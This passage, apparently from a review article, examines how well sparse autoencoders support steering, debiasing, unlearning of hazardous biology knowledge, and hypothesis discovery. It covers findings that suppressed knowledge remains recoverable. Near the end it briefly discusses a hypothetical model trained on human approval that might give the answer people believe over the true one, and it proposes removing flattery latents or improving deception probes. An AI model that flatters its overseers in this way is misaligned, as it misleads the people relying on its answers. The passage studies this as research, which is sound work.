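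Duan's predictions beat simple ones based on how often or how strongly a latent fires, but the benefits varied by model. In GPT-2, latents predicted to be clean were more stable and had less collateral spread. In a small Pythia model only the gain in stability was clear, and in Llama only the reduction in spread. In Gemma-2-2B the benefit was partial. The most informative property also varied, so a rule learned on one model may not work on another. Duan used short Wikipedia passages and a small push at the last token, which is very different from steering a whole conversation. The measures also cover only changes inside the model and in its next-token scores, so they don't show whether steering with a latent that looks clean would avoid the damage to abilities that refusal steering caused.

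## Do more interpretable autoencoders steer better?

Researchers usually compare SAEs by reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability, not by how well they steer. In October 2025, Wang and colleagues published the most direct test of whether an SAE's interpretability score predicts how well it steers. They found a weak link. Given two SAEs, the one with the higher interpretability score steered better about 65% of the time.

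### Ninety autoencoders and 4,005 pairs

Wang and colleagues trained 30 SAEs on a middle layer of each of three open models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B). Each set of 30 covered five designs (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU) at six sparsity levels, from an L0 of about 50 to about 820. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents.

For each SAE, they drew 100 latents at random and calculated their average interpretability score from SAEBench and average steering score from AxBench. For the steering score, the concept that the model had to produce was the latent's own description. They followed AxBench's procedure, with six steering strengths and five test instructions per latent, and GPT-4o-mini graded the responses.

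To compare the two rankings, they used Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every possible pair of SAEs. Ignoring ties, the formula is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steers better, and D is the number in which it steers worse. Suppose three SAEs have interpretability scores of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 and steering scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15. The rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, and opposite rankings give −1.

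Kendall's τ between the interpretability and steering rankings of the 90 SAEs was 0.298. The two rankings therefore agreed on about 2,600 of the 4,005 possible pairs of SAEs and disagreed on about 1,400. The 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 0.16 to 0.42, which corresponds to agreement on 58 to 71% of pairs. τ depends only on order, so a pair with steering scores of 0.15 and 0.14 counts as much as a pair with 0.40 and 0.10. For this reason, τ doesn't measure how much better the more interpretable SAE steers.

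### Differences by sparsity, design and model

The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs and disappeared among the densest:

| Group | SAEs | τ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 about 50 | 15 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| L0 about 80 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| L0 about 160 | 15 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| L0 about 320 | 15 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| L0 about 520 | 15 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| L0 about 820 | 15 | −0.05 | 0.85 |
| JumpReLU | 18 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
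| TopK | 18 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| ReLU | 18 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BatchTopK | 18 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Gated | 18 | −0.20 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 30 | 0.46 | 0.0008 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The p-value is the share of random shuffles of the scores that give a τ at least as far from zero as the observed value. The "95% CI" that the paper prints for each group is the range of τ that shuffling produces, not a confidence interval for τ. With 15 SAEs, for example, shuffled scores usually give a τ between about −0.37 and 0.37. All three negative results are well inside their ranges, so there is no good evidence that interpretability harms steering in any group. After correcting for the 14 tests, only the results for Qwen and for an L0 of about 50 remain significant.

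The group sizes show that each group in these breakdowns fixes one factor and varies the other two, although Wang and colleagues describe them as varying one factor while holding the others fixed. The 15 SAEs at a given sparsity level cover five designs on three models, so only 30 of their 105 pairs compare SAEs for the same model. Someone choosing an SAE usually has a particular model in mind and may want to compare designs at the same sparsity level, but the paper doesn't report that comparison separately.

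Within models, τ averaged 0.33. At matched sparsity it averaged only 0.17, with a confidence interval that includes zero, so sparsity may explain part of the overall link between interpretability and steering. Interpretability scores tended to fall as L0 rose. If steering also got worse as L0 rose, the interpretability score would partly reflect L0. However, Jørgensen and Hansen found little difference in steering between very sparse SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of about 10, and less sparse ones.

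### Two scores from one description

The interpretability and steering scores both depend on the same written description of the latent. If that description is poor, the scorer cannot predict where the latent fires, and the judge looks for the wrong concept in the steered text. One latent in the study had the description "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts", which would make either task difficult. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect how well the language model described the latents.

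Each SAE also had its own set of 100 concepts. An SAE whose sample included "various forms of the word energy" had an easier task than one whose sample was full of phrases about mathematical assumptions. Differences like this add noise, as does testing on only five instructions, and noise pulls the correlation towards zero. The shared descriptions probably make the correlation look stronger than it is, but the study doesn't show which effect is larger.

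The result may also depend on the choice of layer. All the SAEs use activations from middle layers, where Arad and colleagues found few latents that strongly promote particular words. The largest model tested has 9 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger models.

### Choosing latents by token confidence

Wang and colleagues suspected that the link was weak because many latents hardly affect the output, however clear their descriptions are. This is why their selection rule looks for latents that change the model's confidence about its next token, which they measured with

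Cₖ = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ) / k

where p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the k most likely tokens. A lower value means more confidence. They ran each model on the opening "From my experience," with and without amplifying a latent, and took the difference in Cₖ. In the experiments k was 1, so only the top token counted. If amplifying a latent raises the top token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the value changes by −1.39. If the probability drops from 0.2 to 0.05, the value changes by +1.39. Both latents would be equally good candidates.

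The rule ignores which token becomes more likely. A latent that makes the model put almost all its probability on a comma scores as well as one that does the same for a word related to the concept. The rule may work mainly by excluding latents that have almost no effect.

These are the average steering scores, with selection by output score for comparison:

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
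|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports that its new rule improves on selection by output score by an average of 52.52%, but the improvements calculated from its table are 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% on average. The appendix doesn't explain the difference. The 52.52% figure is probably in percentage points. Compared with no selection, the new rule raised scores by 147%, 133% and 104%, while selection by output score raised them by 75%, 71% and 80%. The gaps are 71, 63 and 24 points, which average about 52.6.

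Even 30% may be too high. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues formed groups ranging from the single most extreme latent to the most extreme 20%, measured how well each group steered, and kept the best. Suppose the selection rule were useless, and individual latents' steering scores had a standard deviation of 0.2. The average of five latents would then have a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the best of six unrelated groups of five would average about 0.11 above the true mean, enough to turn a score of 0.14 into 0.25 by luck alone. The real groups overlapped, which reduces this effect, but some were smaller than five, which increases it. The output-score rule had to use the same group size, even if another would have worked better.

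### Does the link disappear after selection?

Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the correlation between interpretability and usefulness vanishes among the selected latents. They base it on a τ of −0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.07. But this τ is for the correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain from selection, not its steering score after selection.

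More interpretable SAEs can steer better even if interpretability is unrelated to the percentage gain from feature selection. Suppose selection raises a more interpretable SAE's steering score from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less interpretable one's from 0.10 to 0.20. Both gain 100%, but the more interpretable SAE still scores twice as high.

Percentage gains also tend to be smaller when the starting score is higher, partly because of measurement error. Suppose two SAEs steer equally well, but noise gives them starting scores of 0.12 and 0.16. If both reach 0.30 after selection, their gains are 150% and 88%. Since the more interpretable SAEs tended to have higher starting scores, we would expect interpretability to have a slightly negative correlation with percentage gain even if it still predicted the final score.

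The interpretability score in this analysis also describes the original sample of latents rather than the selected ones. A direct test would compare the selected latents' interpretability scores with how well they steer. The paper doesn't report this comparison, so it is unknown whether the link between interpretability and steering disappears.

### Comparing individual latents

A correlation between SAE averages doesn't show whether the most interpretable latents within one SAE are the best for steering. The closest to a replication for individual latents is *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026). They steered Pythia-70M, a very small model, with 300 latents from an ordinary TopK SAE and asked GPT-5.1 whether the text had moved towards each latent's description. GPT-5.1 judged that it had in only 6.3% of responses. The rank correlation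 between a latent's interpretability score and its steering success was close to zero, at 0.06.

They then trained a second SAE with a penalty on large weights, which left about 1,700 of its 16,384 latents working. Steering succeeded in 13.0% of responses, and the correlation rose to 0.14. The average interpretability score hardly changed, even though this SAE steered about twice as well as the ordinary one. But the comparison includes only latents for which a language model could write a valid description, and these were all 300 in the ordinary SAE but only 185 of 300 in the second. The reported p-values also appear to be calculated as if three responses from the same latent were independent. If each latent is counted once instead, the correlation of 0.14 is only borderline significant.

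Results from image models are similar. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) scored all 65,536 latents of an SAE trained on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. The interpretability score was how well a latent's activity matched a concept from a fixed list. The paper measured steering by giving a blank white image to a model that uses CLIP to process images, setting the latent to a high value and asking for a one-word description. The steering score was the similarity between that word and the latent's concept.

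They found that 38.7% of latents were above average on interpretability, 43.9% were above average on steering, and 18.8% were above average on both. If the two properties were unrelated, the expected share above average on both would be 17.0%. Of the more interpretable latents, 49% steered well, compared with 41% of the others. Choosing latents by interpretability would therefore help a little, but about half of those chosen would still steer poorly.

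Decoder geometry may be a better guide to how strongly a latent must be steered. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found the lowest strength at which each latent raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Latents whose decoder directions were close to many others needed less strength. The rank correlation between this crowding and the required strength was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and −0.29 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, but it disappeared at the deepest layer tested in Gemma-2-2B. Unlike an output score, crowding can be calculated without running the model.

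Their explanation is that if two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 10 units of one also adds 5 units along the other. If both promote refusal, the effects add up. This overlap could also make steering less precise. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, but Duan found that crowding was the best predictor of how cleanly a latent steers in GPT-2 small. The latents that are easiest to steer with may therefore be among the least specific.

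### Do reconstruction and sparsity predict performance?

The same question arises for the other standard measures. SAEBench is the largest comparison of these measures with performance on other tasks, though it does not test steering of free text. Karvonen and colleagues found that better reconstruction did not always mean better task performance. The Matryoshka design succeeded despite weaker reconstruction, and ReLU SAEs, which had the worst reconstruction of seven designs, did best on probing with a single latent at an L0 above 200.

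More interpretable SAEs could also be worse in other ways. As SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, interpretability scores and reconstruction generally improved, but feature absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Choosing an SAE by its interpretability score would therefore tend to favour more absorption. A low L0 often helped interpretability, while a high L0 gave better RAVEL scores. No single L0 was best for every task, so Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

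Different tests also rank SAEs differently. When Chanin compared four very different SAEs, the average correlation between the tests' rankings was 0.44, and it fell to 0.08 for four variants of the Matryoshka design. A small improvement on one test is therefore little reason to expect an improvement on another.

An SAE can reconstruct a model's activations well even when they contain little useful information. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) compared SAEs on trained and random image models. In some cases, the SAEs reconstructed the random models' activations about as well as the trained models', but classifiers using the latents from the random models had an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.65. For the trained models, classifiers using the original activations had an AUC of about 0.91, and the best SAEs kept at least 90% of that. Training an SAE to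 preserve the model's predictions doesn't guarantee useful features either. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), SAEs trained this way preserved predictions about as well as others but did notably worse on RAVEL and absorption.

There is more disagreement about how sparsity affects steering. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that if L0 is too low, each latent mixes several correlated features, so steering with it pushes the model in several directions at once. The paper suggests that this may partly explain the poor results in AxBench. Steering tests have not shown a clear effect of this kind. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compared 13 SAEs from the same layer and found that neither L0 nor reconstruction error consistently predicted the trade-off between blocking jailbreaks and preserving usefulness. In *Beyond Interpretability*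 (2025), which used steering to improve image classification, accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across an eightfold range of sparsity. A very bad SAE would presumably steer badly, but sparsity and reconstruction error are little help in choosing among reasonable ones.

Another problem with steering several latents at once is that their separate effects may not add up. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at the same point in a small Gemma model. Errors in predicting the combined effects had almost no correlation with reconstruction error (−0.11 to 0.03), but a stronger one with a direct measure of how poorly the separate effects added up (0.20 to 0.43). As with single latents, measuring the effects of interventions was more informative than measuring reconstruction.

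### Why a correlation cannot replace a baseline

None of these correlations shows whether SAEs are better than other methods. If every SAE in the study by Wang and colleagues had scored one point higher on steering, many would have been competitive with prompting, but τ would still have been 0.298. The correlation could be zero or perfect whether the SAEs were all better or all worse than the baseline.

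Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs and ways of selecting their latents. Their highest average after selection was 0.399, well below prompting's scores in AxBench, although AxBench used different concepts and dropped none of them. A study of whether better interpretability could close such a gap would need to test prompting and difference of means on the same concepts as each SAE. It would also need to measure how much steering improves as interpretability rises, because rank correlation compares only the order of the SAEs on each measure.

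## Editing, debiasing and unlearning

A test of editing must measure both how much of the target is gone and how much else has changed. SAEs have beaten other methods in several such tests, but in one of the best known, deleting a short list of words from the data later proved to work about as well as the SAE.

### What an ablation does

To edit a model with an SAE, researchers find latents tied to the unwanted behaviour and either set them to zero (ablation) or clamp them to a negative value. Ablation removes the latent's contribution. Latents are never negative on their own, so a negative clamp also pushes the activation in the opposite direction, much as steering does. For a latent with a value of 3, ablation moves the activation by 3 units against the decoder direction, while clamping at −20 moves it by 23. An edit that works only with a negative clamp is therefore weak evidence that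 the latent held the information.

The simplest way to choose latents is by what makes them fire. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, chose them by their effect on the output instead. They took a measure m of the model's error and asked how much m would change if a latent were zero. Testing every latent separately would take one run of the model for each, so they estimated the change from the slope of m:

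change in m ≈ −h × (slope of m with respect to h)

If the latent's activation h is 4 and each extra unit raises m by 0.1, removing the latent should lower m by about 0.4. The slope can change as h falls from 4 to zero, so they averaged it over ten points in that range.

### A profession classifier that relied on gender

Marks and colleagues used these estimates in a method called SHIFT, which they tested on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women.

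If every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor is a man, no amount of that data can teach a classifier to ignore gender. Let p be 1 for nurses and −1 for professors, and let g be 1 for women and −1 for men. Suppose the classifier computes ap + bg and predicts "nurse" when the result is positive. In the training data p always equals g, so the result is (a + b)p, and only the sum of a and b affects the predictions. A classifier that uses only profession therefore fits the data as well as one that uses only gender. For a male nurse, however, the result is a − b, so the prediction is wrong whenever b is larger than a.

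SHIFT relies on a person to separate the two. Marks and colleagues found the 67 latents that mattered most to the classifier, and looked at the texts that activated each one and the words it promoted. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies, and set those to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

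| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

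The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, which should be about 50%. The last column shows the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. The concept bottleneck is a classifier whose only inputs are measures of how close an activation is to each named concept in a list.

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as training on balanced data. Choosing latents by human judgement also worked at least as well as choosing them using gender labels. Marks and colleagues gave up on a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. The 2026 studies that found neurons readable do not contradict this, because they looked only at units inside MLP blocks, and in much larger models, while Marks and colleagues counted any single coordinate of an activation as a neuron.

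#### Deleting the words instead

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, showed that the task does not need an SAE. It removed pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biased biographies and trained a new classifier on the remaining text. The classifier used layer 1 of the same model and reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% for the worst group, almost identical to the results of SHIFT with retraining.

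The post also found that SHIFT worked largely at the level of words. Ten of the 55 ablated latents came from the SAE on the model's embeddings, which represent each token before the model processes any context. Ablating only those ten gave an accuracy of 85.6% overall and 72.3% for the worst group, while ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. A latent at the embedding can respond to "she" but not to a sentence that implies a woman, so removing it is close to deleting the word.

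One weakness of the comparison is that SHIFT's classifier read layer 4, where word deletion reached only 86.5%, and someone with only the biased biographies could not have measured which layer would work better. But word deletion also reached 92.7% on a different model's embeddings, so its success does not depend on one lucky choice of layer.

SHIFT did remove the classifier's reliance on gender without gender labels, but the experiment no longer shows that SAEs were needed, because word deletion does not use gender labels either. In a 2025 online discussion, Marks accepted that the task had been easier than expected and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. If SHIFT succeeded only because it effectively deleted words, it may fail wherever word deletion fails. The automated benchmark derived from SHIFT cannot resolve this, because Chanin found that its scores often fall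 as SAEs improve.

SHIFT might still have an advantage when nobody suspects an unwanted cue. Word deletion requires someone to know beforehand that the cue is gender, but a person using SHIFT would discover this by reading the 67 latents.

It is harder to remove a stereotype while keeping the underlying knowledge. A word list doesn't help, because the model still has to recognise the same names and words. Shan and Mueller, in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2026), report that ablating selected latents in Gemma-2-9B weakened stereotypes linking race and gender to professions without making the model worse at recognising demographic groups from names. They chose the latents by their effect on the model's output, as SHIFT does. The result suggests that ablation can do more than delete words, at least when the stereotype and the knowledge depend on different latents.

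### Regular expressions

The regular-expression case came from Benchify, a start-up that used a language model to write software tests. Benchify wanted the tests to avoid regular expressions, which are compact patterns for searching text, because tests without them raised fewer false alarms. The model's instructions were long, and when the company changed them to rule out regular expressions, the model began to break other instructions.

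In Tilde Research's *Sieve* (2024), Karvonen, Pai and colleagues used latents that respond to regular expressions and intervened only where those latents fired. They compared this with constant steering, a difference of means and directions from linear probes, and report that SAE methods gave a better trade-off than the baselines throughout the range they tested. The extra SAEs they trained for Llama 3.1 8B also took little compute to train. The accompanying page, Tilde Research's *sieve_coding*, lists a training time of about nine hours on one type of high-end graphics processor, using a billion tokens of code and related text.

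Kantamneni and colleagues describe the case as a success for SAEs where labelled data were scarce. The other methods needed examples that isolated the use of regular expressions, while the SAE already had a suitable latent. But a short program can recognise a regular expression in finished code, so it could have labelled as many examples as needed. It could also have rejected any test that contained one and had the model write another. The study did not include this alternative.

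The intervention was also conditional, so it left much of the model's output unchanged. This makes it hard to know how much of the advantage came from the direction and how much from applying it at the right moment.

When Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why they had become less enthusiastic about SAEs, they wrote that the few successes against clear baselines came mostly from "somewhat niche or contrived settings". They gave this case as an example, because whether a piece of code is a regular expression is a simple concept that an SAE should capture easily. "Niche" seems fair, but "contrived" fits less well because a customer had the problem before anyone thought of using an SAE, although the company had not put the solution into production when the study appeared.

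### Unlearning and the choice of when to intervene

Unlearning aims to remove a body of knowledge from a model while keeping its other abilities. SAEs have mainly been tested on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They are usually compared with RMU, which fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text while keeping those on ordinary text the same.

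A model can pick the right answer by luck, without having any knowledge to unlearn. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, therefore kept only questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options. The older of their two small Gemma models answered 560 of the 1,273 questions correctly in the standard order, but only 172 in every order.

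The first experiment used a single latent that fired on text about evolution and adaptation. On one question, setting this latent to zero had no visible effect, leaving the probability of the right answer above 0.99. Clamping it at −5 changed little. Between about −10 and −20, the probability moved to a wrong option, by which point the original model's knowledge had become inaccessible in 19 of the 24 orders of the answer options. The choice of latent mattered, since random latents that were active on the same question either did nothing or caused large side effects.

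Farrell and colleagues could suppress much of the hazardous knowledge with ten or more latents, but the model lost more accuracy on unrelated questions than it did with RMU for a similar amount of unlearning. The SAE method did less damage by another measure, raising the model's loss on ordinary web text by less than RMU did. The two measures can disagree because damage to a few texts barely changes the average loss. If the chosen latents fire on 1% of texts and raise the loss there by 0.5, the average rises by only 0.005.

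Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the latents' directions mattered. They kept the original latents as triggers but pushed the activation along the direction of a random latent. This worked much worse in Gemma 2, as expected if the direction carries the relevant meaning, but just as well in the older Gemma model. In the older model, the SAE seems to have served to detect when to disrupt the model, and almost any disruption would have worked.

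#### Dynamic guardrails

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, turned the SAE into a detector on purpose. Their method, dynamic SAE guardrails, first calculates

ρ = tokens on which any chosen latent fires / all tokens in the input

and intervenes only if ρ is above a threshold, usually one that 95% of ordinary texts stay below. It differs from the earlier method in three ways:

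| | Farrell and colleagues | Muhamed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which latents | Those that fire often on hazardous text and rarely on ordinary text | Those with much higher squared values on hazardous text than on ordinary text |
| When | At any token where a chosen latent fires | Only if enough tokens in the whole input fire a chosen latent |
| How | Clamps the latents that fired | Clamps every chosen latent at every token |

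In a history question of 20 tokens, the word "plague" might activate one of the latents. The earlier method would disrupt the model at that token. The guardrail would not intervene, because ρ, the fraction of tokens that activate a latent, is only 0.05 and the threshold is 0.2. If eight of the 20 tokens activate a latent, ρ is 0.4 and the guardrail clamps the latents at all 20 tokens. It therefore disrupts the model less than the earlier method does on harmless inputs, and more on hazardous ones.

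On Gemma-2-2B, the guardrail reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions from 100% to 29.6%, where guessing would give 25%. RMU reduced it to 50.0% and the method of Farrell and colleagues to 59.2%. All three kept at least 99% accuracy on 305 unrelated questions. Muhamed and colleagues found that their way of choosing latents lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by a further 8% on average, but strong clamping still damaged unrelated answers without the check on the whole input. Much of the reduction in side effects therefore comes from using that check to decide when to clamp.

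This complicates the comparison with RMU, which changes the weights and so affects every input, while the guardrail can leave harmless inputs untouched. None of the methods in the main comparison had a similar check. As with gated steering, the obvious baseline is a linear probe that detects hazardous questions and triggers a refusal. Without a comparison to such a probe, the result is good evidence for intervening selectively but weaker evidence for using an SAE to do it.

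The unrelated questions, which covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, were also easy to tell apart from the hazardous ones. The guardrail made only two errors on them, both on ageing, the subject closest to biology. Two errors are weak evidence, but a test with ordinary medical or biology questions would be a better measure of side effects.

A second benchmark was harder in this respect. The model had to forget the Harry Potter books but keep what a fan encyclopedia says about them, or forget some BBC articles and keep others. The guardrail removed 95 to 99% of the targeted knowledge, while performance on the material to be kept fell by 4% for the news articles and rose by 5% for the books. Word-for-word recitation of the texts fell by only about 44%.

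Muhamed and colleagues also tried choosing latents without using any hazardous or ordinary text. They searched the latent descriptions on Neuronpedia for "biology" and "cybersecurity" and took the 20 most relevant latents for each. This version still beat RMU and the method of Farrell and colleagues, although they had to try several values to set the threshold. This result is the most direct evidence in this line of work that readable descriptions can reduce an editor's need for labelled data. However, choosing latents this way would also make the guardrail respond to biology in general, rather than only to hazardous biology.

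### Narrow targets

Many deletion requests cover less than a whole subject. European privacy law, for example, can entitle one person to have their data erased. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) tested this case with TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. The model has to forget some of these authors and remember the others, though all the texts have the same style and format.

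They found that ordinary SAEs did poorly and traced part of the problem to the reconstruction loss. Suppose an activation is a sum of uncorrelated parts. If part j has an average squared length of Eⱼ and the SAE captures a share Cⱼ of it, the loss is

E₁(1 − C₁) + E₂(1 − C₂) + …

Capturing large parts therefore lowers the SAE's loss more than capturing small ones, whatever they mean. In one Qwen model, the main directions of the general background had about 329 times the squared length of the main directions left in the target texts after that background was removed. At that ratio, capturing one more percentage point of the background lowers the loss about three times as much as capturing the whole target.

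Their alternative, SCALPEL, adds a loss that compares the latent values of different tokens. For each token from the target author, it computes

−log(A / (A + B))

where A grows with the token's similarity to other tokens about the same author, including paraphrases, and B grows with its similarity to the background texts. The loss is small when an author's tokens share latents that the background does not use. SCALPEL also reserves a separate group of latents for these differences.

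Zehavi and colleagues measured selectivity as a latent's average activity on the target divided by its average activity on the background. The best latents had an average selectivity of about 1.9 in the ordinary SAE and 24.5 in SCALPEL. Removing a latent with a score of 1.9 removes only about twice as much activity from texts about the target as from other texts, so it is bound to have side effects. In three small models, SCALPEL unlearned the target authors with much less damage than the ordinary SAE and was competitive with RMU.

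SCALPEL achieves this by relying on labels, although SAEs were attractive because they did not need them. Like RMU, it requires someone to specify in advance which texts to forget and which to keep. Its remaining advantages are that the original model stays unchanged and that one can inspect which latents the edit uses.

The study also confirmed that reconstruction error alone harms the model. Replacing an activation with the SAE's full reconstruction made the model worse on material it was meant to retain, even when no latents had been removed. Zehavi and colleagues therefore edited the original activation instead.

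### Removed or only suppressed?

These SAE methods change activations while the model runs, but none of them deletes knowledge from the model. Anyone who can switch the edit off can recover the original model. Farrell et al. and Zehavi et al. both acknowledge this.

Suppressed information can also remain recoverable while the edit is active. In tests on the hazardous biology questions, *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) found that almost all the suppressed answers could still be recovered while the latents stayed clamped.

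*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) points out that a low score on the forgotten material does not show whether the model has lost a feature or only stopped using it, and uses SAEs to look for what remains inside. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies the problem in toy networks small enough to analyse fully. Some features that seemed to have vanished from the output came back after a change to a single output bias, a constant that the network adds to its result.

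Farrell and colleagues cite evidence that RMU, a fine-tuning method, also leaves much of the knowledge recoverable. When Muhamed and colleagues retrained models on the hazardous questions, the RMU model quickly regained its accuracy and eventually scored higher than the retrained original model. With the guardrail active during retraining, accuracy stayed near chance for about six rounds before it began to recover. An RMU model with the guardrail added afterwards stayed near chance for all ten rounds.

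Whether suppression is enough depends on who controls the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep suppression in place, even for customers who fine-tune the model through its service. It offers little protection once the weights are public, and it may not satisfy a legal duty to erase data.

One option is to use the SAE to choose the target and then change the model's weights. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this for a model that controls a robot, and Zehavi and colleagues suggest it as the next step for SCALPEL. The edited model can run without the SAE, but it would need the same tests as any other fine-tuned model for whether the removed knowledge can be recovered.

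### When an editor needs to read the latents

Most of these tasks came with examples of what to remove, or with an easy way to produce them, so an editor could measure which directions mattered without knowing what they meant. SHIFT addressed a different problem, in which the wanted and unwanted causes always occurred together and someone had to decide which was legitimate.

Marks considers this the most promising use of interpretability, ahead of finding unexpected problems. A more serious example than gender is a model trained on human approval, which might give either the answer best supported by its information or the answer the human believes. The two answers differ only when the human is wrong, and then the approval labels are wrong too, so more such labels would not separate the two behaviors. Someone who could interpret the latents behind the answers might be able to remove those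 that track the human's opinion.

One reader replied that such cases may be rare, because a team could instead put the effort that interpretability requires into creating better data, such as questions whose answers the team knows but the people giving approval do not. That would often work, though it becomes harder as models take on tasks whose answers nobody can check.

Even where such labels are unavailable, the editor depends on the SAE having separate latents for the two causes and on accurate descriptions of those latents. Descriptions were good enough for SHIFT and for the guardrail built from Neuronpedia searches, but they were a poor guide to which latents would generalise in the probing tests by Kantamneni and colleagues.

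The post on word deletion proposes tests closer to the problem Marks describes. One is to remove latents for flattery from a reward model, which scores answers during training, and see whether it stops giving flattering answers higher scores. Another is to use SHIFT to improve a probe that detects deception. In both cases, the cue to be removed is less likely to consist of a few words. Linear probes and word deletion would be the baselines.

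## Finding what nobody has labelled: data exploration and auditing games

SAEs have worked better for suggesting concepts than for acting on concepts that someone has already named. They can help people find how two collections of text differ, sometimes at a lower cost than having a language model read everything. They have been less useful for exposing behaviour that researchers hid in a model. Searching the training data worked well for this task, and a newer tool that describes activations in sentences had some success without access to that data.

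### When the concept is the answer

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that much of the disagreement about SAEs comes from the difference between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. Tests of detection, steering and unlearning start with a chosen concept, such as dogs or biosecurity, whereas a discovery task produces the concept as its result. For example, a news site may have thousands of headlines, with the number of clicks on each, and want to know what attracts readers. A concept can be familiar and still count as "unknown" in this sense. The site's editors understand surprise, but they don't know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

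A linear probe can't answer the site's question. To train a probe for surprise, someone has to label headlines as surprising or not, and nobody would do that without already suspecting that surprise matters. The site could instead train a probe to predict clicks, but it might predict them well without explaining them, because its thousands of weights would apply to coordinates that each mix many concepts. An SAE supplies thousands of candidate explanations, and the site can use the click data to choose among them.

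Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable latents do less harm in discovery. Once a latent has suggested surprise as a possible influence on clicks, a language model can label every headline for surprise directly, and the site can compare those labels with the clicks. This check removes wrong suggestions, but if the SAE had no latent for surprise, the check wouldn't reveal the gap. Such gaps are a risk because SAEs trained with different random seeds can differ substantially.

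The argument originally rested mainly on two successes. The first was a method for generating hypotheses, which its developers compared with several alternatives. In the second, Anthropic researchers used a close relative of SAEs to trace how a Claude model writes a rhyme. They found that a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line ending in that word, and confirmed this with interventions. Peng and colleagues cite no comparison with another method for the second success. They also accept that SAEs may work well on known concepts. Rakuten's detector of personal data is one example.

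Marks, who sees more promise in editing, attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems that nobody anticipated.

### Hypotheses about clicks and speeches

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues introduced the hypothesis method, HypotheSAEs. It has three steps:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings, with one vector per text.
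2. Find the few latents that best predict the target, such as clicks.
3. For each of these latents, show a language model some texts that strongly activate it and some that don't, and ask for a description of the difference.

One option for the second step is LASSO, a regression that minimises

Σ(y − b − w₁h₁ − … − wₘhₘ)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ|)

where y is the target, the h's are the latent values and the sum runs over all texts. The penalty sets most of the weights to exactly zero. Suppose one latent fires on surprise and another on shock, nearly always on the same headlines. The second adds little to the prediction, so it usually drops out, and the researcher gets a short list instead of many versions of one idea.

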